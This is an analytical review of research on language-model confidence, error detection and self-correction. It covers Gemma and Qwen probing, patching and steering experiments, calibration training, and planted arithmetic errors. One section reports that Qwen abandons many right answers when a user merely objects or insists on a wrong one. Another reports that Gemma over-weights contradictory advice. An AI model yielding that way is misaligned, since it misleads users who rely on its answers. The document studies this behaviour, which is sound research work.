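Kumaran and colleagues ran their experiment in three phases, all with greedy decoding. First, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions without giving any reasoning and rated its confidence by choosing one of ten classes. Next, in a new prompt, they showed Gemma the question and the answer it had given, then a newline, and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma had to reply with a single letter, Y or N. In the last prompt, they showed Gemma the question, the answer and the words "You said:" followed by that letter, and asked what it believed the correct answer was.

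In the second phase, the experimenters recorded the post-answer vector at the newline, before asking the model to check its answer. Neither later prompt included the confidence rating.

Kumaran and colleagues chose trivia because a bare trivia answer has no steps for the model to reread. A model that solves a mathematics problem step by step can find a mistake by rereading its work, but they argue that it can correct a wrong trivia answer only by accessing its knowledge in a different way.

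They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,500 of the questions, and with Gemma on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Gemma rarely changed its answer on entailment or contradiction trials, so the main MNLI analyses cover only the 3,395 neutral trials.

On TriviaQA, Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, a net gain of about 267 questions. McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers corrected with the number changed from right to wrong, gave a statistic of 202.3. These figures imply that Gemma corrected about 310 answers and changed about 40 from right to wrong. Qwen's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%.

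Some of Gemma's small gain may come from the grading. The second answers were often long, so the experimenters had GPT-4o grade both attempts. Its grades matched those from exact string matching on 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second answers. Most of this difference is probably because string matching is unreliable for long answers, but GPT-4o may also have graded the second attempts slightly more leniently.

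### How well Gemma tells right from wrong

When it checked its answers, Gemma accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. These rounded rates give

$$d' = z(0.98) - z(0.68) = 2.054 - 0.468 \approx 1.59,$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(2.054 + 0.468) \approx -1.26.$$

The published values are 1.67 and −1.34. Rounding explains most of the gap, because $z$ rises so steeply near 1 that an acceptance rate of 98.5% instead of 98% adds 0.12 to $d'$. The figure of 68% also seems slightly low. An appendix lists 540 rejections among Gemma's 1,764 wrong answers, so Gemma accepted 69.4% of them. With 98.5% and 69.4%, $d'$ is 1.66 and $c$ is −1.34.

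Gemma can therefore tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it accepts answers so readily that it catches fewer than a third of its errors. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions with equal variance, a model with the same $d'$ and no bias would catch about 80% of its errors, but it would also reject about 20% of its right answers, over a thousand questions in this dataset.

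### The gap between detecting and correcting

Gemma changed 528 of the 540 wrong answers it had rejected and about 328 of the 1,224 it had accepted. About a third of the new answers in each group were right. The check therefore strongly predicted whether Gemma would change an answer, but barely predicted whether the new answer would be right.

Other models show a similar gap. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured how often models were wrong after changing an answer, either when reviewing their own work or when debating copies of themselves. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, the new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases. The range was 65% to 89% in the six self-correction combinations, which puts Gemma's failure rate of about two thirds at the low end. They count every changed answer as a detected error, so their figures include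 changes made for other reasons, such as a fresh calculation that came out differently.

Even with a reliable signal that an answer is wrong, models often fail to correct it. When Tao and colleagues told models which of their answers were wrong, the models corrected between 17% and 41% of them. Guessing among the other three options would have corrected 33%.

Trivia questions have no options to guess from, so Gemma's success rate of about a third is more impressive than the same rate on a four-choice test. But Gemma could achieve it without evaluating each candidate again. In the Australian example, a model that rejects "Sydney" for any reason and takes the next most probable answer will write "Canberra". Rejecting the first answer may need a second-order signal, but the replacement could come from the original token probabilities.

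A model's overall ability may also be a poor guide to how well it corrects its errors. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5 corrected its errors on school mathematics problems at 1.6 times the rate of a stronger model. But Gemma corrected roughly a sixth of its errors, compared with about a seventh for Qwen, the weaker model.

### What predicts the verdict, the change and the correction

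Kumaran and colleagues compared several predictors of what Gemma did next. They trained a separate linear probe for each outcome on the post-answer vector at layer 30 and tested it on held-out trials. They also combined measures from outside the residual stream. For the verdict, they used log-probability confidence, stated confidence and whether the first answer was right. For the later outcomes, they replaced correctness with the strength of the verdict, which is the log-probability of Y minus that of N.

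The paper's main text and appendix tables give slightly different AUROCs. For example, stated confidence predicts the verdict on wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.737 in the text and 0.703 in the table. The figures below come from the appendix tables.

| Outcome | Cases | Log-probability confidence | Stated confidence | Combined measures | Post-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
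| Verdict, wrong answers | 1,764 | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Answer changed, wrong answers | 1,764 | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Second answer right, wrong answers that changed | 856 | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Among wrong answers, log-probability confidence is almost useless for predicting which ones Gemma will reject, but stated confidence is moderately good. This is evidence against the simplest first-order account, and it shows that stated confidence and the verdict share something that the token probabilities don't capture.

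The probe predicts the verdict almost perfectly from a vector that the network computes before it is asked to check its answer. The probe's score correlates at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, 0.60 with stated confidence and 0.21 with log-probability confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's verdict is largely settled before the check, and that stated confidence is a partial readout of a richer internal signal. The second conclusion needs more caution because the comparison favours the probe. The probe uses 5,376 numbers and is trained on the verdicts themselves, while stated confidence is a choice among ten classes.

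A signal can predict the model's verdict without tracking the truth, and the probe's score has a correlation of only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by selecting cases in which a model confidently rejected a right answer or confidently accepted a wrong one. Lu scored the answers in one domain, either mathematics or film trivia, using the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers in the other. In all eight tests, the accepted wrong answers tended to score higher than the rejected right ones, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

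Lu's probes had therefore learned something closer to the model's own judgement than to correctness, although their training labels recorded only correctness. He probed the last answer token instead of the newline, and his selected cases don't show how often judgement and truth conflict in ordinary use. Still, the result makes it more likely that the post-answer vector mainly encodes a judgement or a degree of commitment, which is only as accurate as the model's judgement.

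### Does Gemma know which errors it can fix?

The paper's boldest claim, in the last row of the table, is that the post-answer vector contains information about whether the model can fix its error. The AUROC is 0.614 across 856 cases, about a third of them successful, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.65. The effect is probably real but too weak to guide decisions about individual answers.

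The probe's signal might also reflect how well Gemma knows the topic in general. To check this, the experimenters had Gemma answer each question 20 times with random sampling and counted the right answers. When they added this count to the other measures, the probe still improved predictions of whether the second answer was correct, from 0.915 to 0.934. But 0.915 is far above the 0.475 for changed errors, so this test almost certainly covered a broader set of answers, most of them right from the start. It therefore doesn't show whether the signal reflects general topic knowledge in the 856 cases.

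The experimenters also found that the probe for the verdict and a probe for general knowledge used nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. They didn't include the probe for successful correction in this comparison. In another control, a classifier given only word frequencies and text lengths predicted second-answer correctness with an AUROC of 0.585. If that figure covers the same cases, the post-answer vector improves on it only slightly.

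The replications are stronger. In Qwen, the probe reached 0.679 on 741 changed errors, compared with 0.575 for the combined measures. On MNLI, it reached 0.862, compared with 0.512. However, nearly 90% of the MNLI repairs succeeded, so the 0.862 depends on how the probe ranked only about 70 failures. MNLI also has only three labels, so a model that rejects one has two left, and a probe might do well by detecting which of the two the model usually gets right.

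The probe for successful correction did not transfer between tasks, though it should have if the vector held general information about whether an error is fixable. It scored 0.547 when trained on TriviaQA and tested on MNLI, and 0.477 in the other direction. The verdict probe transferred well from MNLI to TriviaQA, at 0.934, but poorly the other way, at 0.587. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that whether an error is fixable depends on task-specific knowledge. That is reasonable, but it makes the signal less like a general form of self-knowledge.

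### Planted wrong answers

Gemma's own errors are a special sample because each was the answer to which Gemma assigned the highest probability. To test it on other errors, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three wrong answers, called foils, to each of 1,929 questions. The hard foil was a plausible answer from the same category, the easy foil was related to the topic but clearly wrong, and the unrelated foil came from another domain. The prompt introduced every answer, including Gemma's own, as "The candidate's answer".

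| Answer shown | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | Mean stated confidence | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 | – | – |
| Hard foil | 31% | 2.57 | 0.31 | 75% |
| Easy foil | 11% | 3.07 | 0.12 | 93% |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | 0.06 | 99% |

The acceptance rates are safer to rely on than the exact values of $d'$. For unrelated foils, the published $d'$ and criterion together imply that Gemma accepted under 1%, but the reported rate is 2%.

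Confidence and acceptance both fall from hard to unrelated foils. All the conditions use the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain this shared decline, and both measures must respond to the answer itself. The result doesn't show whether the model uses one evaluation of the answer for both the confidence report and the verdict, or evaluates the answer separately for each.

Gemma was much better at catching foils than its own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar "blind spot" in its experiments, where models could correct errors in text from outside but not in their own output. In the foil experiment, every answer had the same label, so nothing explicitly marked which ones Gemma had written. A simpler explanation is how the errors were selected, since any wrong answer Gemma produced is bound to be one it treats as plausible.

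The probe also predicted successful correction much better with the foils, with an AUROC of 0.859 for hard foils, 0.822 for easy ones and 0.813 for unrelated ones. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a larger and more varied set of changed answers. But the task was also different, because Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly the first time. It could often replace a foil with its earlier answer, and 83% to 89% of its changes succeeded. A probe that detected only whether Gemma could answer the question correctly would do well here. The main text describes the behavioural measures as at or near chance in this experiment. That is true of stated confidence, but the strength of the verdict had AUROCs of 0.656 to 0.711.

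### Restoring the post-answer vector

The probes show what information the vector contains. To find out whether the network uses that information to check an answer, the experimenters used 1,000 questions to repeat the patching procedure from their confidence study. When they scrambled the answer but not the question, $d'$ fell from 1.17 to 0.09, and Gemma's average verdict shifted from strongly favouring Y to favouring N.

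Restoring the post-answer vector at layer 30 brought $d'$ back to 0.89, a recovery of

$$\frac{0.89 - 0.09}{1.17 - 0.09} = \frac{0.80}{1.08} \approx 74\%.$$

By this measure, a single vector was enough for most of Gemma's error detection. Restoring the last answer token worked best earlier, at layer 15 ($d'$ = 1.23), and restoring the last prompt token worked best later, at layer 35 ($d'$ = 1.25). This order fits a signal that starts at the answer, passes through the newline and ends where the model writes its verdict. Restoring the token right after the newline, or the token nine positions after it, had no effect at any layer, although probes could predict the verdict from both.

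In the earlier experiment on stated confidence, restoring the post-answer position recovered only 24.3% of the rating. The two percentages measure different quantities, but the prompts may explain part of the difference. Only a short instruction separates the newline from the verdict, whereas the long instructions in the confidence prompt gave information other routes to the rating.

The same experiment on Qwen suggests that it detects errors using both the question's difficulty and an evaluation of its answer. Corrupting the answer lowered Qwen's $d'$ only from 1.44 to 0.83. The experimenters suggest that Qwen could tell a good deal from the question alone about whether its answer was likely to be wrong. Restoring the post-answer vector raised $d'$ to 1.25, recovering about 70% of the loss.

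### Removing it

Mean ablation gave different results. The experimenters replaced one vector at a time with an average over 200 trials, drawn equally from accepted right, rejected right, accepted wrong and rejected wrong answers. Replacing the vector at the post-answer position had almost no effect at any layer. Replacing it at the last answer token in the early and middle layers destroyed error detection ($d'$ was −0.21 at layer 22), but by layer 30 it made no difference.

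Replacing both vectors did more damage than replacing the last answer token alone:

| Vector replaced | $d'$ at layer 27 | $d'$ at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Post-answer position | Within about 0.06 of 1.20 | Within about 0.06 of 1.20 |
| Last answer token | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two positions carry the same evaluation redundantly. At these layers, later tokens can apparently get the evaluation from the last answer token if the newline is unavailable, and partly from the newline if the last answer token is unavailable. Qwen shows the same pattern. At layer 15, removing the last answer token alone left a $d'$ of 0.93, while removing both left 0.45.

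The post-answer vector is therefore sufficient for much of the model's error detection but not necessary for it. Its normal contribution is harder to estimate because ablating a component can have no effect even when the network uses it. The extra damage at layers 27 and 28 shows that the vector matters when the last answer token is missing, but it is weaker evidence that Gemma depends on the vector when both are intact.

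### From detection to self-correction

Kumaran and colleagues measured the verdict in all of these interventions. They did not test whether restoring or removing the post-answer vector changed how many wrong answers Gemma corrected. In their abstract, they claim a causal role for the signal only in error detection, but in their conclusion they extend it to self-correction. The evidence for that extension comes from probes, and for Gemma's own trivia errors it is mainly the AUROC of 0.614.

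Gemma changed 97% of the errors it rejected and only 27% of those it accepted. This difference doesn't establish that detection leads to correction, because the prompt for the second answer contained Gemma's verdict. The high rate of change might come from the written "You said: N" rather than from the model's internal evaluation of its answer.

The appendix partly answers this objection. Among the errors that Gemma had accepted, the probe predicted which ones Gemma would still change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the behavioural measures. The letter was Y in all of these prompts, so it can't explain the difference. The signal could also reach the second answer directly, because the prompts for the check and the second answer open with the same question and answer. The network should therefore compute the same post-answer vector in both, and can use it when producing the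 second answer. Switching the letter between Y and N on otherwise identical prompts would show how much of the effect comes from the letter.

A separate problem is that Gemma had to give its first answers without reasoning, but its second answers often included some. Kumaran and colleagues point out that greedy decoding rules out lucky resampling as the cause of the improvement. They also argue that the improvement requires the post-answer evaluation to give Gemma access to a different weighting of the possible answers. This doesn't follow, because a new prompt and room to reason could also lead to a better answer. A useful control would ask the question again and allow reasoning, but show neither the first answer nor the verdict. If Gemma then answered most of the same 310 questions correctly, the evaluation would have contributed little.

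The MNLI results partly address this objection, because the second answer had to be a single label. Accuracy on neutral trials still rose from 59.4% to 66.1%, so Gemma can make some corrections without written reasoning. But its changes were far from selective. The published rates imply that it corrected about 590 wrong answers and changed about 370 from right to wrong.

The patching experiment also restored the whole post-answer vector, which contains much more than confidence. It might include a copy of the answer, and later layers could compute a verdict from that copy without using any stored confidence. Kumaran and colleagues reply that the newline gives a cleaner view of the evaluation than the last answer token because it isn't part of the answer. That makes a copy less likely but doesn't rule it out. The swaps between questions in their confidence study addressed this problem better,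 but the error-detection experiments have no equivalent.

This last objection matters most for whether the confidence report and the check share a state. The same position affects both, and the verdict probe's output has a correlation of 0.60 with stated confidence. But a vector with 5,376 dimensions could hold separate signals for the rating and the verdict, and restoring the whole vector would restore both. To distinguish one shared signal from two separate ones, an experimenter would have to change only the direction that controls stated confidence and see whether the verdict and the second answer also change.

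## What else changes when the stated number is changed

Researchers have changed models' confidence by steering activations, by training, and by varying what a user says. They can also write a confidence statement into a model's reasoning, which tests the effect of the written number rather than the state behind it. None of four recent studies changed the written number and then measured whether the model corrected its errors, but their results show that calibration can improve while the answers stay the same or get worse.

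### Steering the number within one question

The steering vector that Kumaran and colleagues built for Gemma compared confident and unconfident answers to different questions, so it may also reflect how hard the questions were. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) instead compares activations on the same question, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. For each question, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of a prompt that asks for a confidence from 0 to 100 and tells the model not to solve the problem. Ten versions add a note, ranging from "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities" to "Trust your reasoning process", and the eleventh has no note.

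Let $h_{q,k}$ be the residual stream vector at the last prompt token for question $q$ under prompt $k$. The set $H_q$ contains the prompts under which the model stated a confidence above 75%, and $L_q$ those under which it stated less than 25%. The contrast for one question is

$$\delta_q = \frac{1}{|H_q|}\sum_{k \in H_q} h_{q,k} - \frac{1}{|L_q|}\sum_{k \in L_q} h_{q,k},$$

and the steering vector $v$ is the average of $\delta_q$ over all questions with at least one prompt in each set. Miao and Ungar add it at every token the model generates:

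$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activation vectors in that layer. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the added vector is three quarters as long as a typical activation. In the Gemma experiments it was at most 15% as long.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, steering moved Llama's average stated confidence from 45.3% to 18.2% at $\alpha = -0.75$ and to 85.8% at $\alpha = 0.75$. A steering vector built only from MATH also moved Llama's average on trivia questions, with a range of 6.0% to 76.5%. The same test on Qwen gave a much smaller range, from 52.7% to 64.3%.

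This method holds the question fixed, but the high and low ratings of a question come from different notes, so $v$ might partly encode an instruction to be cautious. Miao and Ungar nevertheless state that the method also controls for prompt framing. Their results section also describes the vectors as contrasts between the top and bottom quartiles of confidence. If those quartiles pooled different questions, the vectors could also reflect question difficulty.

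Miao and Ungar also mention that when a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the solutions became less accurate the more steering moved the rating. They give no figures for this, and a vector large enough to move the rating that far might simply disrupt the model's mathematics. They treated the effect as a nuisance and avoided it by steering only the prompt that asks for a rating. The answers came from a separate, unsteered run, so steering could not affect them.

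The location of the steering matters too. Adding a vector while the model writes the number can change the number without affecting any evaluation the model made earlier. The Gemma experiments steered the post-answer position, which a later check could also use. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* interprets stated confidence as a readout of readiness to commit. *Not One Belief* reports that steering in that study also changed how often Gemma models withheld an answer. Withholding an answer is closer to error detection than to correction, since the model doesn't have to find a better answer.

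### A separate direction for accuracy

Miao and Ungar also tested whether the models' activations contain a better estimate of their accuracy than their stated confidence. They had each model attempt every problem 50 times, recorded the share of correct solutions, and trained a linear probe to predict that share from the activations. In Qwen, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the stated confidence. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

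Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the cosine alone is weak evidence that stated confidence and accuracy are represented separately. A stronger test removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy from the activations. The probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance, and in the reverse test the probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96%. The two signals therefore overlap little, at least in what a linear probe can read.

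This accuracy is a property of the question, so the probe's target is the same for every attempt, and the probe reads the activations before the model has answered. The experiment therefore shows that a model's rating of a question makes little use of the information in its activations about how likely it is to answer correctly. It doesn't show how the model evaluates an answer such as "Sydney" after writing it, which is when error detection takes place.

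Miao and Ungar found the directions in a different way and got a different result. They subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, did the same for accuracy, and compared the two differences. Their cosine similarity rose to 0.26 when the model only had to rate the question, but fell to −0.63 when it had to rate and solve it. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and attribute it to interference between the two tasks. However, the combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they report taking all activations from the end of the prompt. If so, the model's reasoning could not have influenced those vectors, because attention is causal, and the change must come from the prompt's wording or from how the model prepares for the task.

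To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each question. They then looked up the steering strength that would, on average, produce that number, and applied it. On MATH, the expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. They call this a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these figures give factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

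The improvement is large, but the probe supplies the estimate and the steering makes the model state it. Showing users the probe's output could give much the same result. The steering hasn't changed the model's own access to that estimate, so there is no reason to expect the model to catch more errors.

### Training models to predict their accuracy

Training can change the network itself, so it seems more likely to affect how a model evaluates its answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The five datasets were academic questions and arithmetic problems, each in four-option and ten-option versions, and medical questions with four options. Whole topics, such as ophthalmology and philosophy, appeared only in the test sets.

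Yax and colleagues had the models give their confidence before answering, so that the confidence would reflect whether a model knows the answer rather than whether it can verify one it has already given. Their results therefore concern what a model can predict from the question and its options, not its second-order evaluation of a finished answer.

The researchers trained small sets of added weights, called LoRA adapters, and a linear probe on the network's final output to predict the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Before training, the models' written confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with this probability. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 on the test topics. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first comes from a written number and the second from a probe.

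To find out what the models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, output consistency. It measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one of the $M$ options:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option, right or wrong. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97 and "Canberra", "Melbourne" and "Perth" 0.01 each. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

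On medical topics outside the training set, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On four-option arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

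The arithmetic test set contained easy multiplications similar to the training problems. Yax and colleagues suspected that this similarity explained the difference, so they tested every trained model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on academic and medical questions. The more a test question differed in meaning from the training questions, the more the models' confidence resembled consistency. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training.

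Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition because the model uses a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to a third-person view because the model has learned from examples how well it does on certain kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn. That knowledge barely transfers to new topics.

The probe might have found consistency only because it sat at the end of the network, where the answer probabilities are about to appear. When everything was retrained with the probe in the middle, the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The probe still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy on arithmetic, which makes a simple leak from the output unlikely. It could still be using surface cues, since some questions may be worded in ways that usually leave models undecided. Training one model to predict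 another model's consistency would show how much of the signal is available without access to the internal state of the model being predicted.

Consistency, the signal that transfers, is the less useful one for error correction. It is computed from the same probabilities that select the answer, so confidence based on it is close to what Fleming and Daw call first-order. Yax and colleagues conclude that calibration training may not teach models to detect their confident errors in general.

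The adapters left the networks unable to answer questions, so all the answers came from the original models, which the training had not changed. This setup therefore could not have measured any effect on correction.

### Re-asking, agreeing and supplying an answer

*Not One Belief* comes closer to testing correction, because it tracks both confidence and answers across a conversation. In its main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gave short answers to 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. The user then replied by asking again, agreeing, or calling the answer wrong and giving a different one.

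The study measured confidence in four ways before and after the message. The first two were stated confidence and likelihood. The third was P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked to judge whether its answer is true or false. The fourth was a linear probe, fitted to predict whether first answers were correct and then left unchanged.

| User's second message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
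|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell by similar amounts after all four messages, but the number of repaired errors ranged from 0 to 65. A drop in stated confidence was therefore almost useless for predicting whether the model would fix its answer. The 65 repairs don't count as self-correction, because the user supplied the answer and the model often copied it.

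The first two rows are direct evidence on whether stated confidence and error detection draw on a shared state, because P(True) is a form of error detection. When the user asked again or agreed, stated confidence fell by 0.10 and P(True) hardly changed. On a slightly smaller set of the same questions, P(True) was also better at separating right first answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.564 for stated confidence. If one state supplied both, something else must have strongly influenced stated confidence.

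That is still possible. The user's message doesn't directly manipulate the state behind the report, and a longer conversation may just make Qwen write lower numbers. Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote higher numbers after all four messages. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed the exact pattern in the table, though the measures also disagreed in the other models.

An objection that offers no alternative answer, "I think that's wrong", tests self-correction better. The user sent it whether the answer was right or wrong, so it gave no evidence about which it was. Qwen replaced 12 of its 81 wrong answers with right ones and abandoned 71 of its 119 right ones. Its stated confidence fell by 0.16, about as much as when the user supplied the right answer.

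Qwen did have some ability to detect its errors. In another test, the user asked again and then offered the option to abstain. The model abstained on 94% of the answers that had stayed wrong and 62% of those that had stayed right. If abstaining counts as rejecting the answer, this corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.25. The model corrected none of the wrong answers on which it didn't abstain.

The study concludes that such errors are hard to undo without supplying the answer. In preregistered replications with more questions and three other models, each message that didn't include an answer repaired fewer than 15% of the errors under the planned scoring. However, some of the methods gave the models little chance to correct themselves. The message that asked again included the instruction "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong". Asking the original question in a fresh chat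 repaired none of the 81 errors, but the same prompt should produce the same answer under greedy decoding. In the error-detection study by Kumaran and colleagues, the same Qwen model did improve after judging its answer in a separate prompt.

### Two biases when a model reconsiders

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025; a version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) reports that confidence and revision moved together. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model with a known accuracy, and then chose again. The experimenters varied whether Gemma could see its first answer.

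Showing Gemma its earlier answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21. When the answer was visible and no advice followed, Gemma never changed it. When another model supposedly disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 39.2% of cases if the answer was visible and 85.0% if it was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues compared these changes with Bayes' rule. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of option B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy recommends A. The probability of B should fall to

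$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63,$$

so Gemma should keep B. But with its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice on average 2.58 times as strongly as it should have. At that rate its confidence in B would fall to about 0.37, and it would switch. Gemma even tended to follow opposing advice with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is worthless on a two-way question, when its initial confidence was below 0.77. It gave supporting advice close to the right weight. In the journal version, Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva and their co-authors describe the two effects as competing biases, one toward the first answer and one toward contradiction.

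These results are weaker evidence for a shared state than they first appear. The experimenters computed Gemma's confidence from its scores for "a" and "b"; Gemma never wrote one. Those same scores determine its choice, so the confidence and the choice can hardly change independently. The study also counts changes of mind regardless of whether the new answer is better or worse.

### Why better calibration needn't improve correction

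Adjusting the numbers after the model has finished can improve calibration without teaching the network anything about its errors. In their study of advice, Kumaran and colleagues divided Gemma's scores by 3.3 before converting them to probabilities, a standard method called temperature scaling. They chose 3.3 because it gave the lowest calibration error on separate questions. This lowers a confidence of 0.90 between two options to 0.66, but the preferred option stays the same. The order of the answers from most to least confident also stays the same, so the AUROC cannot improve.

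Calibration error can also fall because the answers get worse. In *Not One Belief*, Qwen's stated confidence was too low to begin with, averaging 0.28 when 59% of its answers were right. After the user insisted on wrong answers, accuracy dropped to 44% and average confidence to 0.10. The expected calibration error fell from 0.497 to 0.375, even though the model had corrected no errors and had abandoned 30 right answers in the full set of 200.

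Training may still improve both confidence reports and error correction when it changes the weights that produce the answers. Jang and colleagues trained those weights, and their models began to check themselves more often. Yax and colleagues used a similar target, the model's accuracy on each question, but trained only adapters that were not used for answering. To test whether the extra checking improves correction, researchers could train the shared weights, then count how many wrong answers the model fixes and how many right answers it loses with the confidence number hidden.

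## Errors planted in a chain of reasoning

Experimenters can also change the text a model is working from, by inserting a confidence number the model didn't choose or a mistake in its reasoning. An experimenter who plants a mistake knows where it is and can run the same problem with and without it. When a model makes its own mistake in a long solution, someone first has to find the wrong step. Problem difficulty can also confound the results, as it did in earlier experiments.

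*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used an early version of this method. The experimenters had a language model write a mistaken version of one sentence in a chain of reasoning, and the model under test continued from there. If the final answer changed, the written reasoning had influenced it. They were not testing whether the model noticed the mistake.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) argues that some planted errors should be easier to fix than others. A model can fix a miscopied number by looking back at the question, but it has to redo the calculation to fix a miscalculated one. If later steps repeat the wrong value, the text contains more evidence for it.

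### A corrupted arithmetic problem

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in two- to four-step solutions to arithmetic problems. A program generated 500 problems with correct solutions, then made 900 versions with one wrong step each, giving 1,400 traces in all. It used five types of error: a value one too high, a value ten times too large, a wrong unit, a wrong operation, and a percentage confused with its complement, such as 70% instead of 30%.

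In a hypothetical problem of this kind, a shop receives 4 boxes of 6 pens and sells half of the pens for 3 euros each. How much money does it take in?

| Step | Clean trace | Trace with the wrong operation in step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pens received | 4 × 6 = 24 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| 2. Pens sold | 24 ÷ 2 = 12 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |
| 3. Money taken in | 12 × 3 = 36 | 5 × 3 = 15 |

The program computes the later steps from the wrong value, so only step 1 contains a mistake. The question still includes the 4 boxes of 6 pens, so a model could detect the mistake and recover.

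The experimenters tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and two variants of Qwen3-4B, one of which reasons in writing before it answers. In the main test, the clean and corrupted prompts for a problem differed only in the value given for the first step.

### Detecting an error and predicting a failure

Goel and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell corrupted prompts from clean ones. They then evaluated its score $s$ in two ways:

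$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{detect}} = \Pr(s_{\text{corrupted}} > s_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{fail}} = \Pr(s_{\text{failed}} > s_{\text{other}}).$$

The second measure covers only corrupted traces. A trace counts as failed if the model got the final answer wrong but had solved the clean version.

The probe detected corruption with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five variants. The best measure based on token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. But the probe predicted failure no better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues conclude that a model can represent an error internally without that information affecting what it writes.

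The result is weaker than it looks, because the probe was trained only to separate corrupted prompts from clean ones, not to rank corrupted prompts by outcome. Another direction in the same activations might contain information about failure, and this test would miss it.

The test also had few failures. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the paper's 258 traces per model across three conditions imply 86 problems in each, so at most about 27 could count as failures. The standard version of Qwen3-4B went from 29.1% correct on clean problems to 27.9% on corrupted ones, a net loss of one problem. If ten of the 86 traces were failures, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.5 would run from about 0.3 to 0.7.

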